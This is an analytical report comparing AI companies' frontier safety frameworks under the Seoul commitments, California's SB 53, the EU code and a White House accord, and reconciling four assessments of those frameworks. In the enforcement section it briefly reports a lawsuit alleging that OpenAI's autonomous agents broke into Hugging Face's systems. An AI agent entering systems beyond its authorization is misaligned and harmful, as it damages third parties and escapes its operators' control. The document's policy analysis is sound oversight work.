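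Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies subject to both sets of rules. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily meet California's revenue threshold, and their largest models probably meet the computation threshold. Smaller signatories such as Cohere, Magic, Inflection AI and 01.AI probably don't have enough revenue. IBM, Samsung and Naver have enough, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to them unless they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is unlikely for a maker of on-device models like Samsung. Nvidia said it had no frontier models in development, but that wouldn't exempt it if one of its models exceeded that figure.

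SB 53 may apply to developers based abroad. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* notes that the law isn't expressly limited to developers in California, and predicts that the state will apply it to companies that sell AI products there. That could include Z.ai or MiniMax if they met both size tests, though California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the state.

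Six signatories had no framework in December 2025, and none of them is certain to be required to publish a full one. Mistral comes closest because it signed the EU code, but the code may require only a confidential document. California's legislators anticipated part of this gap, writing that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

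The EU's lower threshold applies more widely, perhaps more widely than its drafters intended. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or also use measures of capability.

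### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have publicly penalised a company over its framework. The EU has had little time to do so, because the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after companies were expected to start following the code. New York's law isn't yet in force.

In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* on a private class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The suit could make OpenAI pay for harm, but it would not enforce the framework.

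The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Several violations would cost more, and an official finding that a company had ignored its own safety policy could embarrass it, but the fine alone wouldn't deter a developer with a valuable model to launch.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more, because outsiders rarely see whether a company keeps its promises. An employee could notice, for example, if Amazon's evaluators failed to report a result above a threshold. Kodama and Chen explain that all California-based employees are protected from retaliation if they report to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a breach of their employer's published policy. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risk.

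The public may still learn little about individual companies. From January 2027, California will publish yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated.

### Have the frameworks improved?

The frameworks that companies revised while these rules were taking effect cover more risks, but they don't consistently contain more of the Seoul elements. The two capabilities that Microsoft added in 2026, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are among the four risks that the EU code requires companies to manage. But Microsoft also lengthened its review interval and now promises only the yearly review that SB 53 requires, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise.

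xAI's June 2026 framework has a better halting commitment than its predecessors but no longer makes its thresholds public. The AI Office may have the details, because the code requires companies to describe and justify their tiers in the framework. If so, a regulator can now assess xAI's thresholds better than before, while the public can assess them less well. That suits an EU rule designed for supervision, but the Seoul signatories promised to set out their thresholds publicly.

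Companies could satisfy both by publishing the text they submit to the EU and redacting only what would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. SB 53 allows redactions on those grounds if the company explains them and keeps the full text for five years. Drafting shouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since anyone may copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code.

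### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) made a further voluntary pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on outside checks, because paragraph VIII of the Seoul text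 lets a company involve no outsiders if it says so. But the four layers include no thresholds, no duty to publish a framework or the auditor's findings, and no commitment to halt. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before, and the text leaves open whether they could later become law.

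## What the comparative assessments found

Four groups have each compared many companies' frameworks, and their results seem to contradict each other. In December 2025, METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the same twelve companies a median score of 18%. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and gave none of their frameworks more than a B-. The Midas Project's highest grade in February 2025 was also a B-.

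The figures differ mainly because the four groups asked different questions.

| | Midas Project | METR | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, revised March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Companies | The original 16 signatories | 12 with a framework | The same 12 | 9 leading developers, including 7 signatories |
| Evidence | Frameworks, and conduct where known | Frameworks | Frameworks | Frameworks, other public material and a company survey |
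| Standard | Every component of the Seoul pledge, plus a letter grade | Nine elements, present or absent | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | Letter grades in six areas, one of them frameworks |
| Main result | 10 fell short; best grade B- | 6 frameworks have all nine | Median 18%, best 34% | Best framework grade B- |

### What each assessment measured

The Midas Project came closest to testing compliance with the Seoul commitments. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge, and it gave six companies an F. The other six signatories passed, but none scored above a B-. A company could evidently pass with a mediocre framework, since the Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its director, Tyler Johnston, called the grades one opinionated take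 on what the commitments said and, where there was evidence, how companies carried them out.

METR quotes the passages that cover each element and counts the element as present, without grading the frameworks, so a vague promise counts as much as a firm one. For example, Nvidia's mention of pausing development "when necessary" counts the same as OpenAI's promise to halt development at a defined threshold.

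Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded how fully each framework addresses each criterion. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the criterion, 25% means it gives limited information, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute this assessment in detail more easily than the other three.

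A high score doesn't prove that a framework is good. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could score well for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. They also give two values for some scores, such as 38% and 42% for G42's governance, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores given here describe the 2025 texts. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

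The Future of Life Institute relied on a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Panel members graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and their grades were averaged. Z.ai has no framework but still received a framework grade of D-, one step below xAI's D, because reviewers gave it some credit for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Because companies could get credit without a framework, the grades can't be used to measure how much difference publishing one makes.

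### Similar rankings at very different levels

| Company | METR: elements present, out of 9 | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
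| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |

The assessors largely agree on which frameworks are better. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements also have the six highest scores from Stelling and colleagues, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. Cohere is last on both lists. The Future of Life Institute graded five of the publishers and ranked them in the same order as Stelling and colleagues, except that it swapped Google and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues scored one percentage point apart.

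This agreement would be stronger evidence if the four teams had been independent. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI had also advised G42, which it ranked third.

Rankings change more when an assessor looks beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other conduct, gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues themselves credit Meta for describing in its framework how an attack might unfold and how it will monitor models after release, and mark Google down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The broader assessment is probably a better guide to which company is safer, but the Seoul commitments called for a published framework, and Meta's was more explicit on these points.

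### Why 18% is not a rate of compliance

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a proposal for managing frontier AI risks that three of them had co-written. The proposal adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, some developed over decades. They call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, and many go beyond the Seoul commitments. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover entirely new categories of risk, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Both measures would be valuable, but no signatory promised either at Seoul.

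The scores for risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, show how much this matters. Every company scored below 25%. Meta came first with 22%, which the team calculated in three steps:

1. Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, 10% for attaching probabilities to them, and zero for expressing its tolerance entirely in numbers. The average is 28%.
2. That average makes up 80% of the score for risk tolerance, so it contributes about 22 percentage points.
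3. The remaining 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, including whether it consulted the public or regulators. Meta scored zero for this.

A framework with a perfect verbal description of intolerable harm, but no probabilities and no consultation, would score about 27%. Such a description could meet the requirement in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments for a threshold and examples of intolerable situations. The low scores therefore show mainly that companies don't say how likely a catastrophe must be for them to consider the risk unacceptable.

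Some of the lost marks do reflect the absence of content the Seoul commitments call for. Google scored 10% for the verbal description of its risk tolerance because it referred to a heightened risk of "severe harm" without defining the phrase. Eleven of the twelve companies also scored zero for seeking guidance on their risk tolerance, a criterion close to paragraph II's request for input from trusted actors.

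In other places, the total is too forgiving as a guide to Seoul compliance. The policy on pausing makes up a fifth of a group of criteria, that group makes up 65% of one dimension, and there are four equally weighted dimensions:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25% of the total

Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion for the policy it had before February 2026. If that score had then dropped to zero, its total would have fallen by only about 1.6 points, from 34% to roughly 32%, still well ahead of third-placed G42. A company could therefore abandon the halting commitment, the most demanding promise in the Seoul text, with almost no effect on its total score.

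The study is more useful for showing what companies could realistically add. A framework that copied the best available provision on every criterion would score 51%, a score that Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling".

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

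The gap is largest in governance, where companies can borrow established practices such as risk committees and audits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that most companies haven't adopted these practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That explanation seems right, although the ceiling is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours scores that were too generous.

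On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest. Nvidia leads on safety drills, and Cohere, which ranks last overall, has the clearest process for prioritising risks by likelihood and severity. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders could copy. Stelling and colleagues also offer the explanation that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out.

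### Accountability: everyone has it, or almost nobody

The assessments' findings depend on how strict their criteria are, most clearly for accountability. METR counts accountability as present if a company says it intends to set up internal and external oversight, and finds it in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues look for specific arrangements.

| What the framework must contain | Companies that meet the standard |
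|---|---|
| An intention to have oversight (METR) | 12 of 12 |
| A procedure for deciding whether to proceed, scoring at least 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Any role for internal audit | 5 of 12 |
| Board-level risk oversight, scoring at least 50% | 2 of 12: OpenAI and Naver |
| An executive risk officer, scoring at least 50% | 1 of 12: Anthropic |

Nine companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, so the median is also zero. Paragraph VI doesn't require companies to appoint one. OpenAI scored zero on this criterion but 90% on two others, for its Safety Advisory Group and for the board committee that can reverse a decision. Its zero therefore doesn't show that it has no accountability.

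METR's standard, by contrast, is too lenient. It accepts an intention to set up oversight, which doesn't establish who is responsible for what, the core of paragraph VI. The criterion on decision procedures is closest to the Seoul text because it covers who decides and on what basis, so nine of twelve is a better estimate than twelve or one. Nine may be slightly low, since Cohere scored 10% despite specifying that its Chief Scientist makes the final decision on a launch.

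### Where the verdicts conflict

The Midas Project and METR disagree most clearly about Meta. The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that hadn't fulfilled every component of the pledge. Ten months later, METR found that Meta's framework, published before the Midas Project's review, contained all nine elements METR looked for.

Both verdicts can be correct because METR's list omits several Seoul requests. The Midas Project didn't specify in its announcement which component Meta missed. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest it may concern governance, where Meta scored only 15%, despite having the second-highest score for analysing risk (27%). A framework can carefully describe catastrophes and conditions for halting, as Meta's did, and still explain too little about who checks the company's work.

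Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 18% overall, the median score, but 74% for measures to protect its models from theft, the highest of the twelve. Amazon covers security, which is part of Seoul paragraph III, in more detail than any other company, devoting nearly three pages to it and naming the encryption standards it uses. METR credits Amazon with eight elements and finds only one missing, a condition for halting development. A reader interested in paragraph III would therefore rank Amazon near the top, but the missing condition would matter more to one interested in paragraph IV.

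The assessments of halting are harder to reconcile. METR found conditions for halting development and deployment in the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score for this, 50%, to Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and no more than 25% to anyone else. For xAI, they cited its emergency shutdown clause, but that clause says "may", which by their own rule should score lower than "will". It is hard to see why xAI scored higher than Microsoft, which firmly promises to pause.

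xAI also seems to have received too little credit elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues report that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards, and give as an example a limit on how often attempts to get past them succeed. But xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted queries is measurable, whatever its other weaknesses. Neither disagreement would change xAI's total by much, and the published reasoning makes both easy to find.

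### Have companies weakened their promises to pause?

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the panel's view, but the institute's detailed discussion suggests that fewer reviewers held it. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and one reviewer described the changes at the other three companies.

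The finding fits Anthropic best. OpenAI and Meta loosened some terms but kept a commitment to halt. "Voided" is too strong for Google, which still requires the risk to be acceptable before it releases a model at a critical level.

Stelling and colleagues found a broader loosening when they compared two versions each of xAI's and Google's frameworks.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text in 2025 |
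|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | Outside red teams may see unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google | AI research threshold gives twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | "Substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates |
| Google | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

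These changes make the frameworks harder to check, even where the companies' practices stayed the same. Google may still use the same three councils, for example, but readers can no longer tell which body is responsible. Stelling and colleagues point out that a revision can also reflect learning, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or backed away from its commitments unless it explains the change. They credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite.

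Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks currently work better for companies' own learning than for holding companies accountable to outsiders. Flexible wording is reasonable in an internal tool, because companies are still discovering which practices work, but it fits less well with the Seoul pledge, in which companies promised to use their frameworks to demonstrate what they had done.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, used publicly disclosed behaviour to score sixteen companies on the commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, although METR finds such protections in eleven of the twelve safety frameworks. This suggests that companies promise more on security than they publicly show.

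### Was publishing more common than the required content?

Signatories published frameworks more often than they included thresholds in them, but this means little without the size of the gap and its cause. Only a published framework can count as containing thresholds or any other element, so publishing must be at least as common as including any one of them. If 12 of 20 companies published frameworks, at most 12 can have published thresholds.

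In METR's survey, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, and 9 of those 12 had capability thresholds. The share of all signatories with published thresholds is the product of the two rates:

60% published × 75% of publishers had thresholds = 45% of signatories

The 60% is a share of all signatories, while the 75% is a share of only those that had already published, so comparing the two doesn't show that content was more common than publishing.

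A fairer method is to count companies that published no framework separately from those whose framework lacked the required element. Eight signatories had no framework by METR's definition, and three more had a framework without capability thresholds, so failure to publish was the larger obstacle for this element. The same eight fall short on every element, while the number of publishers that fall short depends on what the standard requires. The last three rows below use the scores from Stelling and colleagues, with 50% as an illustrative pass mark.

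| Element and standard | Publishers that meet it | Publishers that don't | Share of 12 publishers | Share of 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability, present | 12 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Capability thresholds, present | 9 | 3 | 75% | 45% |
| Condition for halting development, present | 8 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| Thresholds and both halting conditions, present | 6 | 6 | 50% | 30% |
| Policy on pausing, at least 50% | 4 | 8 | 33% | 20% |
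| Thresholds defined in words, at least 50% | 3 | 9 | 25% | 15% |
| Executive risk officer, at least 50% | 1 | 11 | 8% | 5% |

Missing content and failure to publish are equally large obstacles when four publishers meet the standard, because eight then fall short and eight never published. If fewer than four meet it, missing content is the larger problem. The gap between publishing and content in this table can be anything from zero to 55 percentage points, even though the text of the frameworks is the same throughout.

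The effect of strictness is clearest in the two rows on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave nine companies at least 25% for thresholds defined in words, and these are the same nine that METR lists as having capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia got 10%. The two teams therefore agree on which companies have thresholds if the pass mark is 25%. If it is 50%, only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI pass.

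The results also depend on what counts as publishing. If IBM's and Samsung's documents count, 14 signatories published and 6 did not. Nine of the 14 had capability thresholds, so five published without them, nearly as many as did not publish at all. Including these two weak documents raises the publication rate from 60% to 70% but lowers the share of publishers with thresholds from 75% to 64%.

The Midas Project's early 2025 results for the original sixteen signatories provide a rough check. Ten of the sixteen appear on METR's later list of companies with published frameworks. If all ten had published at least a draft by early 2025, and the six companies that passed were among them, then six signatories fell short because they had not published and four because they left something out. On those assumptions, failure to publish was again the more common problem, though only slightly.

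The Seoul standard for thresholds probably lies between the one METR used and the one Stelling and colleagues used. Paragraph II requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so having a threshold isn't enough. But it doesn't require several tiers of thresholds for each risk, and having such tiers helped Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reach 50%. Between three and nine of the twelve frameworks would then have qualified in December 2025, and missing content would have been a larger obstacle than failure to publish only if the number was three. For halting, METR counts six frameworks that qualify and the stricter count is four, so between six and eight publishers fall short, which is close to the number of signatories that never published.
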